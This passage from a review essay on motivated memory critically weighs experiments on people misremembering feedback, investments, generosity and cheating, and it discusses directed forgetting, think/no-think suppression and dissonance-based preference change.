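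Zimmermann gives two pieces of evidence against explanations of this kind. First, students who had expected to do badly also remembered good feedback better. If they had been guessing from their expectations, they should have done better at recalling bad feedback. Second, about 25% of students with bad feedback answered "I don't recall", compared with 4% of those with good feedback. That answer paid nothing, so anyone who had truly forgotten would have done better to guess. In a similar task about three-digit numbers, only one person in 45 chose it. Zimmermann concludes that students were avoiding the memory.

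The students might also have remembered correctly and chosen not to say so. They answered anonymously behind a curtain, which makes this less likely, but some might still have been willing to give up two euros to avoid writing down that they had lost every comparison.

Before mentioning the feedback, Zimmermann also asked the students to describe the parts of the first session. Students who had received good feedback recalled an average of 1.3 of the two parts about the intelligence test, while those who had received bad feedback recalled 0.8. The two groups recalled the unrelated parts about equally well. Perhaps people avoid thinking about the test because it would remind them of a painful result. But the difference in recall of the test parts falls to about 0.3, and is no longer clearly different from zero, after adjusting for students' ranks and how far the feedback should have changed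 their beliefs.

When Zimmermann raised the payment for a correct answer from 2 to 50 euros, accuracy after bad feedback rose from 50% to 77%. Accuracy after good feedback was 85%, slightly lower than before and not significantly higher than after bad feedback. If a quarter of students had merely switched from "I don't recall" to a random guess among the four answers, accuracy would have risen by about six points, not 27. Many students therefore still had the memory and either searched for it harder or became willing to report it. However, the 2-euro sessions ran in early 2016 and the 50-euro sessions in October 2017, so students were not randomly assigned to a payment, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

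People seem able to remember bad news when they know they will need it. Zimmermann told another group of students, just after their feedback, that in a month they would need to judge their rank accurately. A month later, bad feedback had lowered their estimates by about 16 points, about as much as it had lowered other students' estimates on the first day.

### Is it only a matter of mood?

People might remember good feedback more easily because most of them are in a fairly good mood. Psychologists use the term mood congruence for the tendency to more readily remember things that match how one feels. It would produce the same results as a wish to think well of oneself, except in people who feel bad, who should remember bad feedback better if mood is the cause but good feedback better if the wish is.

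*Is motivated memory (just) a matter of mood?* (Prati and Saucet, 2025) tested this by repeating Zimmermann's experiment with 294 people in Lyon, mostly students. A month after the feedback, just before the memory question, each person watched about four minutes of pleasant, neutral or unpleasant film. The films changed people's moods as intended. On a nine-point scale of how pleasant they felt, people averaged 7.6 after the pleasant clips, 5.4 after the neutral ones and 1.8 after the unpleasant ones.

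Students tend to be happier than other people, and a short film might not change a mood that has lasted for weeks. Prati and Saucet therefore also surveyed 753 adults from a sample chosen to represent the US population, and grouped them by how they had been feeling. They took a shorter test and answered the memory question ten days later. The table gives the percentage of people who remembered their feedback correctly.

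| | Good feedback | Bad feedback | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon, neutral film | 89 | 75 | 14 |
| Lyon, pleasant film | 82 | 71 | 11 |
| Lyon, unpleasant film | 88 | 77 | 11 |
| US, better mood than most | 72 | 65 | 7 |
| US, worse mood than most | 74 | 63 | 11 |

People in a bad mood still remembered good feedback better than bad. The evidence is stronger in the survey (p = .011) than in the laboratory (p = .079). Both figures come from one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction and so halve the usual p-value. These results make it unlikely that mood explains the whole bias, but it may still have a smaller effect. The laboratory experiment had about fifty people in each cell, so the gap between memory for good and bad feedback has a standard error of seven or eight points. Mood could have changed that gap by ten points without Prati and Saucet detecting it.

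The survey's low-mood group was the less cheerful half of the population and may have included few people with depression. Prati and Saucet's results therefore don't contradict the meta-analyses they cite, in which clinically depressed people remember negative information better than positive.

The size of the gap may be the more important result. It was 41 points in Zimmermann's study, 14 in Prati and Saucet's closest repetition, and 9 in the survey as a whole. The survey's shorter delay could explain some of the decline, but the students in Lyon waited a month, as Zimmermann's did. About one in eight of the Lyon students didn't return for the second session, while Zimmermann lost only one person from the original memory group. The gap in Lyon would be misleading if people with painful results were more likely to stay away, but it is at least as likely that Zimmermann's first estimate was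 too high. The effect is probably real and much smaller than 41 points.

### Remembering the verdict but not its weight

People can also remember bad feedback correctly but forget why they should believe it. In *The motivated memory of noise*, Hagenbach, Jacquemet and Sternal (2025) gave participants a message about how their intelligence compared with others'. The message was sometimes wrong, and participants learned how informative it was. Later, everyone saw the message again, so they could not forget it, but only some were reminded how informative it was.

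Without the reminder, people who received bad messages reported them as less informative and kept a better opinion of themselves. In other versions, the messages were so uninformative that even a positive one should have counted as bad news, and people tended to overstate how informative the positive messages were.

It is as if the researcher in the opening example remembered the complaint about her statistics but came to think the editor had only glanced at them. Zimmermann's memory question would not detect this kind of distortion, so studies that ask only what the feedback was may underestimate how much people protect themselves.

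### Managers and investors

*Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2022) studied 239 managers of food and drink stores, who had more at stake than students taking a puzzle test. Their employer ranked them against one another every quarter. The median bonus was about 22% of base salary for the quarter, and the company held parties for managers with high ranks. About two months after the managers had seen a ranking and discussed it with their superiors, the researchers offered each of them $1.50 for recalling their rank to within ten places.

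The top-ranked managers remembered their rank accurately, but the others made substantial errors, mostly in their own favour. The limits of the scale don't explain this bias, although, as with school grades, the best performers had no room to err upward and the worst had little room to err downward. If managers were only forgetful, those at the top would err downward about as much as those at the bottom err upward, and those in the middle would err equally in both directions. Huffman and colleagues found neither pattern.

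They also asked the managers to predict their next result, and compared the predictions with a statistical forecast from each manager's past ranks. Among the 77 managers with a long enough record, 48% predicted a better result than the forecast and 21% a worse one. Managers with flattering memories were especially likely to be overconfident. Flattering memories may cause overconfidence, but a manager who is sure that she is good may also fill a gap in her memory with a good rank. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't vary what the managers remembered. It also doesn't show what effect a larger payment would have had.

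Another field study, by Sial, Sydnor and Taubinsky, compared 1,292 gym members' memories with their attendance records. According to Amelio and Zimmermann, the members overestimated how often they had gone and, relatedly, how often they would go. Sial and colleagues treat motivated memory as only one plausible cause. A person who intends to go every Tuesday may also remember a planned visit as one that happened.

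*Investor Memory* (Gödker, Jiao and Smeets, 2025) reports three experiments that allow stronger conclusions about cause. In the first, 229 people, mostly business and economics students in Hamburg, chose between a safe bond and a risky stock, then watched the stock make twelve gains or losses. The researchers asked them without warning how many of each they had seen, either immediately or a week later. The table shows the average error among people who had chosen the stock.

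| | Asked at once | Asked a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | +0.27 | +0.89 |
| Losses | −0.28 | −0.73 |

After a week, people remembered 23% more gains and 10% fewer losses than had occurred. Their errors were slightly flattering at the start and grew with time.

People who chose the stock may have been optimists to begin with, so everyone in the second experiment, which 498 people completed, had a stock. After a week, those who had chosen theirs remembered 0.36 too many gains on average. The error was 0.11 for those who could earn 50 pounds or dollars for a perfect answer, instead of 8, and 0.18 for those whose stock the experimenters had assigned. Neither of these smaller errors was significantly different from zero. Gödker and colleagues conclude that people suppress losses to protect their image as investors, but only when they made the choice themselves.

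The figures don't support that conclusion well. The difference between 0.36 and 0.11 is about as large as its standard error, so the larger payment may have had no effect. When Gödker and colleagues compared the two payments directly, the larger one reduced the error only among people who scored high on a questionnaire about self-deception. The evidence that choice matters is even weaker. People who were assigned a stock underestimated their gains when asked immediately, so their memories became more flattering by 0.49 of a gain over the week, compared with 0.48 for people who chose their stock.

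These losses also may not have threatened people's self-image. In the first experiment, nobody could have known whether a stock was good before buying it, so a loss was bad luck. In the second, people saw three earlier results for each stock, so choosing well took some skill, but the bias was smaller. People may simply remember pleasant outcomes better, as the older adults did with pictures that had nothing to do with them.

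The third experiment, with 487 people online, is better evidence that the memories are sincere. A week after watching their stock, people could bet up to 100 points that they had picked the better of two stocks. Some saw a list of the results as they decided, and the others relied on memory. Among people whose choice looked wrong given the results, those with the list bet 32 points on average and those without it bet 46. Someone who remembered the losses but was embarrassed to report them would have had no reason to bet on a bad choice.

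### Generosity and cheating

People also want to think of themselves as fair, and they have more control over how fairly they act than over how well they do on a test. Economists study fairness with the dictator game, in which one person decides how to split a sum of money with a stranger who has no say.

Amelio and Zimmermann summarise five experiments of this kind that Carlson and colleagues ran in 2020. In the first, people made five splits, answered some unrelated questions, and then recalled the average share they had given away, with a bonus for getting close. On average they remembered giving more than they had. In later experiments, people first said what they considered fair. Only those who had given less than their own standard remembered being more generous than they had been.

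People who gave little have more room to err upward, just as students with a D do. But the pattern held whatever amount people gave. Someone who gave 30% inflated the figure if they thought half was fair, but not if they thought 20% was. In the last experiment, the computer imposed splits that other participants had chosen, and the errors largely disappeared, although the amounts were similar. Both results suggest that people misremember because they chose to fall short of their own standard. The results are also hard to explain by mood or by a general preference for pleasant memories.

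Saucet and Villeval (2019) gave people twelve choices between a fairer and a more selfish division. After an eight-minute filler task, people recalled amounts from these choices more accurately when they had chosen the fairer option. When a computer made the choices, accuracy did not depend on whether the division was fair, so selfish divisions aren't harder to remember in themselves.

However, participants were not randomly assigned to be selfish or generous, so the generous ones might have better memories in general. Saucet and Villeval gave everyone an unrelated memory test, and controlling for its results did not change the finding.

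Surprisingly, paying for accuracy in this experiment improved memory only among people who had chosen the fair option, whereas Zimmermann's 50 euros helped only people who had received bad feedback. Müller (2022) found that people in Kenya who had had more children than they once wanted later overestimated how many they had wanted. Payment improved their answers to neutral memory questions but not to this one. Amelio and Zimmermann list high stakes among the things that limit motivated memory, but they base this on Zimmermann's experiment and on the investor study, where the effect of pay is doubtful. Perhaps only a large sum overcomes people's reluctance to recall unwelcome memories, and smaller sums encourage them to search for memories they don't mind finding.

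In an earlier experiment, Li (2013) found that people also forget unpleasant events that were not their fault. One player could trust another with some money, and the second could share it or keep it all. Players whose partner had kept everything were less likely to remember correctly their partner's choice or their own.

Galeotti, Saucet and Villeval (2020) asked whether people forget their own cheating to feel better about themselves or to excuse what they do next. Participants silently picked a section of a wheel, saw a number appear on each section, and reported the number on theirs. Higher numbers earned more money and nobody could check the reports, so participants could cheat on each of twenty turns. Others had to click on their section before the numbers appeared, which made cheating impossible. Galeotti and colleagues identified likely cheats by their improbably high numbers.

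Three weeks later, everyone tried to recall how often they had reported each number. Just before this, some learned that they could give back part of their earnings, and that they should if they had cheated. In this group, the likely cheats made larger errors than people who had been unable to cheat. Likely cheats who heard nothing about giving money back remembered about as well as everyone else. Galeotti and colleagues conclude that people misremember more to justify keeping the money than to protect their self-image.

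The timing suggests another explanation, because people heard about returning the money only moments before recalling their reports. The news could not have affected what they stored or how often they thought about it during the three weeks. It could only have changed how they searched their memories or what they were willing to write. Someone who remembers cheating and wants to keep the money has a good reason to pretend otherwise. The experiment shows that people give less accurate accounts of their cheating when the truth might cost them money, but it doesn't show that they have forgotten it.

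The best-known claim about forgetting one's own misdeeds has weaker support than the findings above. Kouchaki and Gino (2016), in *Memories of unethical actions become obfuscated over time*, reported that people's memories of their unethical acts became less clear and vivid than their other memories, and called this "unethical amnesia". A faint memory can still be accurate, so even if the finding is right, people may not get the facts wrong. Stanley, Yang and De Brigard (2018) tested accuracy in three studies where people imagined acting unethically, and found no unethical amnesia in any of them. Imagined misdeeds may be too mild a test, but Kouchaki and Gino had claimed that the effect extended to them. The dictator-game experiments are better evidence that people misremember their own bad behaviour, though they show modest errors about amounts rather than amnesia.

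Amelio and Zimmermann compare eleven studies of motivated memory, and by their count only two, Zimmermann's and the investor study, have designs that establish cause. Researchers can randomly assign who gets bad news but can't easily assign who behaves badly, so the evidence on conduct depends more on comparisons like the one with the computer's choices.

### When people make their past look worse

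People sometimes underrate their past selves. Conway and Ross (1984), in *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had*, compared students who took a study skills course with others on the waiting list. Afterwards, students who had taken the course remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time. Those on the waiting list showed no such bias. The course didn't improve grades, but students who remembered their earlier skills as worse could believe that it had helped. Months later, those who had taken the course also remembered their grades for that term as better than they were.

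The same students therefore remembered one part of their record as worse than it was and another as better, and both errors supported the belief that they had improved. Researchers who asked only about the students' earlier skills would have concluded that they were hard on themselves. But the students could have made these errors without being vain. Someone who assumes that courses work, and who can't remember exactly how well she used to study, may reasonably infer that she must have been worse. She is also filling a gap in memory, but with a belief about change rather than a belief about ability.

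The feeling attached to a memory can also change while the facts stay the same. *Life Is Pleasant—and Memory Helps to Keep It That Way!* (Walker, Skowronski and Thompson, 2003) reviews studies in which people rated how pleasant or unpleasant events felt when they happened and how they felt later. Unpleasant feelings faded faster than pleasant ones, though mild depression disrupted this pattern. Walker and colleagues argue that people are not misremembering how they felt at the time. A manager may remember exactly how low she ranked last year and that she was miserable about it, but no longer mind very much.

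This means people can have a rosy view of the past without forgetting anything. It may also reduce the need to forget, since a failure that no longer hurts is less of a threat. But people's memories of their grades and investments became more biased over time. If people were only avoiding pain, the bias might be expected to shrink as the pain faded. Gap-filling explains the growth more easily, because people have more gaps to fill as time passes.

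## Can people forget on purpose?

People can forget on purpose, but in most experiments the effect is small. Since Freud, one explanation of self-protective forgetting has been that people push painful memories out of mind. If people couldn't do this when an experimenter asked them to, there would be little reason to think they do it unprompted.

### Three laboratory methods

Two of the methods are called directed forgetting, meaning forgetting that follows an instruction to forget material already studied. In the item method, participants see words one at a time, each followed by an instruction to remember or forget it. The experimenter later tests their memory for all the words, including the ones they were told to forget. Hall, Fawcett and colleagues (2021), in *Emotional memories are (usually) harder to forget*, pooled studies of this kind. People remembered neutral items 19.6 percentage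 points better when told to remember them than when told to forget them. For emotional items, the gap was 15.1 points.

Researchers often attribute this gap to selective rehearsal, according to *Selective remembering and directed forgetting are influenced by similar stimulus properties* (2022). People hold each word in mind until the instruction appears, then repeat it if they have to remember it and drop it if they don't. On this view, the item method affects encoding, and people forget a word because they never learned it properly. In *Directed Forgetting of Negative Self-Referential Information Is Difficult*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2013) instead favour the view that the instruction to forget triggers an active process that cuts off attention to the word. They cite brain scans that show more activity in frontal areas after an instruction to forget than after one to remember. But the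 scans don't rule out selective rehearsal, because dropping a word might take effort without further weakening the memory.

In the list method, participants study half a list of words before the experimenter unexpectedly tells them to forget it. They then study the other half and are tested on both. They studied the first half expecting a test, so poor encoding can't easily explain why they forget it, and most explanations concern retrieval instead. One is that people inhibit the whole first half, which makes it hard to retrieve. Another is that their mental context changes. Someone who wants to forget the first half may start thinking about something else, and so study the second half in a different frame of mind. They are still in that frame of mind at the test, which gives them few cues to the first half. If the context explanation is right, a daydream between the two halves should cause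 as much forgetting as the instruction does, and thinking back to the start of the session should undo it.

The third method, the think/no-think task, comes closest to what people usually mean by pushing a memory away. Michael Anderson and Collin Green introduced it in 2001 as a model of repression. Participants first learn pairs of words, such as "waffle" and "maple", until they can produce the second word when they see the first. The experimenter then repeatedly shows the first words alone. If "waffle" appears in green, participants think of "maple". If it appears in red, they have to keep looking at it, usually for about four seconds, while keeping "maple" out of mind. A third set of pairs, the baseline, doesn't appear at this stage. At the end, participants try to recall the second word of every pair. If they recall fewer suppressed words than baseline words, suppression has made those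 words harder to recall.

Without a baseline, the benefit of practising some words can be mistaken for forgetting of the others. In *Memory Suppression Does Not Slow Down, but Retrieval Practice Speeds Up* (Wolsink, Jacob and Merz, 2026), participants recalled 96% of the words they had practised, 89% of the baseline words and 87% of the suppressed words. Seven of the nine points between practised and suppressed words therefore come from practice. The item method has no such baseline, so part of its 20-point gap probably reflects extra work on the words people had to remember.

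### Inhibition or interference?

Someone who has suppressed "maple" might fail to recall it for either of two reasons. The memory itself may have become less accessible, which psychologists call inhibition, or another thought may block it, which they call interference. For example, a participant who avoided "maple" by thinking of breakfast whenever "waffle" appeared may now think of breakfast first.

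Experimenters try to separate interference from inhibition by testing people with a new cue, such as "tree" and the letter M. Interference between "waffle" and "maple" shouldn't affect this test, because "waffle" isn't part of it. If people have inhibited "maple" itself, they should struggle to recall it from any cue. But the new cue isn't perfectly independent, because a participant who sees "tree" and can't think of an answer may well run through the earlier pairs.

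The results also depend on how people are told to avoid the memory. In direct suppression, they block it without putting anything in its place, and in thought substitution they think of something else. *Everything you ever wanted to know about the Think/No-Think task* (Nardo and Anderson, 2024) reports that direct suppression reduces activity in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in recalling events, while substitution leaves that activity unchanged or raises it. *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval suppression* (Clark, Todorovic and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of the task, found that substitution led to more forgetting than direct suppression on tests with the original cue, but less on tests with a new one. One would expect this if substitution works mainly by interference and direct suppression works at least partly by inhibition.

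*Intentional forgetting needs intentional remembering* suggests that the forgetting may instead be a side effect of remembering something else. Participants in the think/no-think task spend much of their time retrieving the green words, and these may crowd out the red ones. But competition from the green words should also make the baseline words harder to recall, so it doesn't by itself explain why people forget more of the red words. Perhaps the reminders keep bringing the red words close to awareness, where they compete with the green ones. I think inhibition is the better explanation of forgetting after direct suppression, but not by a wide margin.

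### A small effect that doesn't always appear

Nardo and Anderson count more than a hundred published think/no-think studies, about a dozen of which failed to find the effect. Bulevich and colleagues (2006) reported one of the best-known failures. Another is *Suppression-induced forgetting* (Wiechert, Loewy and colleagues, 2023), a registered replication, which means a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected data. It tested 150 people over video calls, using direct suppression and both kinds of cue. The effect was close to zero (d = 0.03 with the original cue and 0.06 with the new one). The online setting may explain this result, since Nardo and Anderson report that members of the same group later found the effect with the identical procedure in a laboratory.

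Because of such failures, Clark and colleagues did a meta-analysis of 500 effects from 120 studies. The average effect was between about d = 0.20 and d = 0.40.

| Type of test | Loss of memory compared with baseline |
|---|---|
| Recall, original cue | about 6 percentage points |
| Recall, new cue | about 5 to 6 points |
| Recognition | about 2 to 4 points |

Many experiments use about twelve pairs in each condition, so a loss of six percentage points is less than one word. The results varied widely between studies, more than chance would predict. More repetitions led to more forgetting, at least with the original cue. The effect was larger for people's own memories and worries than for words or pictures, which is encouraging for applying the result outside the laboratory.

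An average effect this small makes the low number of failures suspicious. If the true effect is d = 0.30, an experiment with 30 people would detect it only a little more than a third of the time, so a literature made up of such experiments should contain far more than a dozen failures in a hundred. Some of the studies were much larger, and some procedures probably produce stronger effects, but unpublished failures are probably part of the explanation too. Wiechert and colleagues note that an earlier meta-analysis by Stramaccia and colleagues found signs that some non-significant results were missing.

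In a preregistered laboratory experiment with 80 people, Wolsink and colleagues found only borderline evidence for the effect. The difference between suppressed and baseline words was statistically significant (p = .040), but a Bayesian analysis slightly favoured no effect. For unpleasant words alone, people recalled 90% of the suppressed ones and 92% of the baseline ones, which isn't a significant difference. Perhaps people had learned the words too well, since a strong memory can weaken a lot before someone fails to recall it. Wolsink and colleagues anticipated this and also measured how quickly people answered, but suppression didn't reliably slow them down.

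Supporters of the task reply that it needs careful instructions and participants who follow them, because people who secretly check whether they still remember "maple" are practising it. This plausibly explains some failures. But if so, the effect may depend on conditions that are rare in everyday life, where nobody trains people to suppress a memory or checks that they are doing it properly.

Nardo and Anderson describe a much larger test now under way, a registered replication with about 4,000 people in 21 countries, led by a committee of supporters and sceptics. It was on the programme of *Forgetting By Design* (2026), an APS conference symposium whose organisers describe memory suppression as real but sensitive to context.

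### Can people suppress their own faults?

Almost all of this research uses unthreatening words like "maple". Yang and colleagues used the item method with more personal material. They showed 25 Chinese students 120 unflattering adjectives and asked whether each one described one person, either themselves or the famous writer Lu Xun. After each judgment, the researchers told the students to remember or forget the adjective. The table gives the percentage of adjectives that students later recognised.

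| | Told to forget | Told to remember | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged about oneself | 67 | 76 | 9 |
| Judged about Lu Xun | 55 | 67 | 12 |

The instruction made less difference when the adjectives concerned the students themselves, and Yang and colleagues conclude that negative information about oneself is harder to forget. The evidence is thin. The difference between the two effects only just reached significance (p = .048), and it nearly disappears on the d′ scale. All the adjectives shared the same lures, so the false-alarm term cancels out when one d′ is subtracted from another. Calculated from the average hit rates, the effect of the instruction is z(.76) − z(.67) = 0.27 for oneself and z(.67) − z(.55) = 0.31 for Lu Xun.

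The adjectives were also all negative, so the experiment can't show whether faults are harder to forget than virtues. The safer conclusion is that the students could forget unflattering words about themselves to some extent, and found this no easier than forgetting the same words about someone else. This fits earlier experiments cited by Yang and colleagues, in which people forgot both pleasant and unpleasant memories from their own lives when told to.

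Satish, Hellerstedt and colleagues (2022) came closer to studying real self-threat in *EEG evidence that morally relevant autobiographical memories can be suppressed*. They asked 34 students to describe and title ten memories of behaving badly, such as by lying or hurting someone, and ten of behaving well. A day later, the students saw each title sixteen times, in green or red, and reported each time whether the memory had come to mind.

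Memories of bad behaviour intruded on 20.3% of attempts to suppress them, compared with 17.2% for good behaviour. If people were especially good at keeping their misdeeds out of mind, the bad memories should have intruded less often. The bad memories were also older and slightly less vivid, so neither recency nor vividness explains the difference. With practice, intrusions of both kinds fell from 25% of attempts in the first half of the task to 12% in the second. However, the students were reporting on their own thoughts, and some may have learned what the experimenters hoped to hear.

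Suppression didn't significantly change how well the students could describe the memories afterwards. The experiment was a weak test of this because it had only five memories in each condition and no baseline. It also used only misdeeds that the students remembered and were willing to write down, which excluded any they had already managed to forget.

Even when people forget events from their own lives after suppressing them, the effect may not last. Nardo and Anderson describe experiments in which people recalled suppressed personal memories in less detail immediately afterwards, but not when tested again months or a year later. The benefit of practising the other memories had also disappeared by then, so a single session may be too little to change an old memory for long.

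### Training people to suppress their worries

Mamat and Anderson (2023), in *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, tried longer training with fears about the future. They trained 120 adults online for three days during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each person listed feared, neutral and hopeful events and chose a cue word for each. About half then practised suppressing their fears and the rest practised suppressing neutral events, 36 times per event.

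Right after training, people recalled fewer key details of the suppressed events than of baseline events, and found them less vivid. Three months later, neither difference remained. Mental health improved more among those who had suppressed fears than among those who had suppressed neutral events, but the difference was barely significant (p = .045). This advantage had also disappeared overall after three months, though people who were more anxious at the start benefited more, and their benefits seemed to last. Most participants said they had kept using the technique, so people will suppress unwelcome thoughts without being told to, at least after someone has taught them how.

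These results seem to conflict with the older finding that trying to suppress a thought makes it come back more often. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* compares the two kinds of experiment. In the older kind, people try not to think of a white bear, and they have to keep the bear in mind to know what they are avoiding. In the think/no-think task, they respond to a reminder that soon disappears. A person trying to forget a humiliating review might be in the first situation when she broods at home and in the second when she has just passed the editor in a corridor.

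Suppression may also be worse than other ways of dealing with a memory. *Efficacy of stimulus discrimination training for reducing unwanted memories in student journalists* compared suppression training with training people to notice how a reminder differs from the original event. After watching a traumatic film, the students trained in suppression had more intrusive memories than the other group and found them more distressing. This comparison was with another kind of training, so suppression could still have been better than doing nothing.

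Research on intentional forgetting gives little reason to expect that people who forget a fault will generally replace it with something more flattering. *A systematic review and a meta-analysis on the relationship between intentional forgetting…* (2026) covers 27 publications on whether such forgetting is linked to false memories. Forgetting increased false memories in 15 results, reduced them in nine and made no difference in ten, and the meta-analysis found no overall relation. This doesn't contradict the gap-filling account of school grades, because someone who has forgotten a word from a list has less to reconstruct it from than a student who has forgotten a grade, and can usually leave the space blank.

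### The missing motive

In nearly all these experiments, people forget because someone asked them to. The results show that people can forget on purpose, but they may seldom do so unasked, or may do so for reasons other than self-protection. Someone might suppress a memory of being rude at a party because it is unpleasant, because it distracts them from work, or because it threatens their belief that they are kind. Only the last reason is self-protective, and experiments that instruct people to forget can't show which reason people act on when no one asks them to.

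The best evidence linking deliberate forgetting to self-protection comes from repressors, people who report little anxiety but want to appear virtuous. Myers and Derakhshan (2004), in *To forget or not to forget*, gave repressors and other people a directed forgetting task with negative words. Repressors forgot more of the words they had been told to forget, but only when they had rated how well the words described themselves, and only in private. If they had been trying to impress the experimenter, the difference should have been larger in public. *Retrieval-induced forgetting in repressors* (2014) reports a similar pattern with a different method, in which recalling some items makes related ones harder to recall. Repressors showed extra forgetting only for negative information about themselves.

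These results fit self-protection well. But in Myers and Derakhshan's control condition, where nobody was told to forget, repressors recalled as many negative words as everyone else. They seem to have been better at forgetting faults only when told to. The evidence is mixed, since *Self-Serving Episodic Memory Biases* reports a difference between repressors and other people without any such instruction.

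Retrieval suppression also doesn't explain some of the uninstructed forgetting well. Suppression builds up over repeated reminders, but mnemic neglect appears a few minutes after a single reading, with no reminders in between. A more likely cause is that people didn't think much about the criticism when they read it. Suppression is a more plausible explanation for Zimmermann's students, who had a month to avoid thinking about their test results. But a larger payment apparently led many of them to remember their bad feedback, while Nardo and Anderson report that paying people for accuracy doesn't undo the forgetting in the think/no-think task. If both findings are right, the students had probably avoided searching for the memory without making it harder to retrieve.

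## Do people rewrite the choices they made?

People often misremember their earlier opinions and choices in ways that fit what they think now, and they do this in experiments without being asked to. It is harder to say whether they do it to protect themselves, because a person who has forgotten what she used to think can make the same errors by guessing sensibly.

### Why a false memory would help

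In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort when their thoughts conflict with one another or with what they have done, and that they change their thoughts to reduce it. He called this discomfort cognitive dissonance. Suppose someone turns down a job in a city she loves for a better-paid job elsewhere. Everything good about the job she turned down and everything bad about the one she took conflicts with her decision. If it is too late to change the decision, she can still reduce the discomfort by coming to think less of the city.

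Her new opinion creates another conflict. If she remembers how much she loved the city, she has to explain why she no longer does, and may suspect that she talked herself out of it. She would avoid this if she misremembered what she used to think. She could also misremember the jobs themselves, such as by recalling that the one she turned down had the long commute.

Dissonance doesn't always threaten a person's self-image. Choosing a disappointing jam doesn't imply an important fault such as poor judgment, as choosing the wrong career might. Evidence that people reduce dissonance is therefore not always evidence that they protect their self-image.

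### Forgetting that one has changed one's mind

In 1970, Daryl Bem and H. K. McConnell tested how well people remember their earlier attitudes. In their method, described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), people write an essay arguing against their own view. Those who think they chose freely to write it usually move toward the essay's position, while those who were required to write it or were paid a lot don't. Bem and McConnell then asked people what their attitude had been a week earlier. The control group remembered accurately, but people whose attitudes had shifted said they had held the new attitude all along.

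George Goethals and Richard Reckman found larger errors in 1973. They asked high school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing children to racially integrate schools. A week or two later, they put the students into groups of three who all supported busing or all opposed it. A fourth student, secretly working for the experimenters, argued persistently against the group's view. The opponents became much less opposed, and most of the supporters came to oppose busing.

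The students then tried to recall their original opinions, knowing that the experimenters had the first questionnaire and would check their answers against it. Those who hadn't been in a discussion were accurate. The former supporters remembered having been against busing, and even more strongly than the original opponents did. None of them said that the discussion had changed their mind.

Dissonance could explain the results of the essay experiment, but Bem had a simpler account, called self-perception theory. He argued that people often don't know their own attitudes directly and infer them from their behaviour, as an observer would. A student who freely wrote an essay in favour of something concludes that she must be in favour of it. If asked what she thought last week, she draws on the same evidence, without feeling discomfort or hiding anything from herself.

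One way to test the two theories is to remind people of their original attitude before measuring the new one. Dissonance theory predicts that attitudes will change more after a reminder, because it makes the conflict more obvious (Greenwald, 1975). Bem's theory predicts less change, because people infer their attitudes from their behaviour only when they have little other evidence. But the test isn't decisive, because someone reminded of her old attitude may stick to it to seem consistent, even if she feels the conflict.

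Asking people about their reasoning doesn't help either. Elliot Aronson and Philip Zimbardo, two leading dissonance researchers, told Nisbett and Wilson that they had tried this, Aronson occasionally and Zimbardo routinely. Aronson's participants typically found the theory plausible and thought that other people had probably reasoned that way, but that they themselves had not.

Inference explains the busing experiment better than dissonance does. The students had done nothing that conflicted with their opinions. They had heard some good arguments, and they probably assumed that their views on such a subject don't change much from one week to the next. In the study skills course, by contrast, students assumed that they had changed and so remembered their earlier skills as worse. Some students in the busing experiment may have been embarrassed that one person had persuaded them, but a false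 answer was a poor way to hide it, since the experimenters could look up their original opinions. However, they had stated their new opinion just before recalling the old one, which may have made the new one hard to set aside.

A large replication has since cast doubt on the essay method. In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues reported results from 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. Some wrote an essay against their own view after the experimenters stressed that they could refuse, others wrote one without much choice, and a third group wrote about a neutral topic. Attitudes after the essay were about the same whether or not people had a choice, but both groups who argued against their own view differed from the neutral-topic group.

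This is a problem for both theories, because people should feel less dissonance about an essay they had to write and shouldn't treat it as evidence of what they believe. Perhaps the people with little choice still felt free to refuse. A simpler explanation is that people who spend time thinking of arguments for a position find some of them convincing. The memory errors don't depend on which explanation is right, since Goethals and Reckman produced them by ordinary persuasion.

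### Does choosing change what people like?

Much of the other evidence for dissonance comes from a design that Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. People rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate everything again. The chosen item usually goes up and the rejected one goes down. Researchers call this spreading and measure it as

spread = (C₂ − R₂) − (C₁ − R₁)

where C and R are the ratings of the chosen and rejected items, and 1 and 2 stand for the first and second ratings. For decades psychologists took a positive spread to mean that choosing had changed what people liked.

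Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that a positive spread can appear even when nobody's preferences have changed. Suppose 100 people each rate two posters 6 out of 10, but these ratings are imprecise. Half of the people actually like poster A at 7 and poster B at 5, and the reverse is true for the other half. When they choose, 80 pick the poster they like more and 20 hastily pick the other one. The second ratings are right on average, so the chosen posters average 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6 and the rejected ones average 5.4. The gap between chosen and rejected posters was zero in the first ratings, so the spread is 1.2 points.

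The choices simply gave the experimenter better information about preferences than the first ratings did. Researchers often dropped the people who chose the item they had rated lower, about 25% of participants. When they did, adding a control group that rated twice without choosing didn't solve the problem, because the remaining choosers had unusually clear preferences while the control group still included everyone.

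Chen and Risen also had people rank items twice before they made any choice. The items people later chose had already risen in the second ranking, so the choice can't have caused the rise.

They offered a mathematical proof that the method always produces a positive spread, even in people with fixed preferences. Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the proof is wrong, although the result holds when the first ratings are equal. When the first ratings differ, the average spread can be negative. Suppose everyone likes poster A at 6.5 and B at 5.5, and the experimenter looks at people who happened to rate them 7 and 5. Three quarters choose A. The second ratings average 6.5 and 5.5, so the gap shrinks from 2 to 1. That gives a spread of −1 for people who chose A and +1 for people who chose B, for an average of −0.5.

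Alós-Ferrer and Shi conclude that the older studies are still informative, because an error that can be positive or negative shouldn't produce a positive spread so consistently. That conclusion seems too generous, since researchers usually ask people to choose between items they rated similarly, and the error tends to be positive for such items. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, also simulated people with fixed preferences and found a misleading positive spread.

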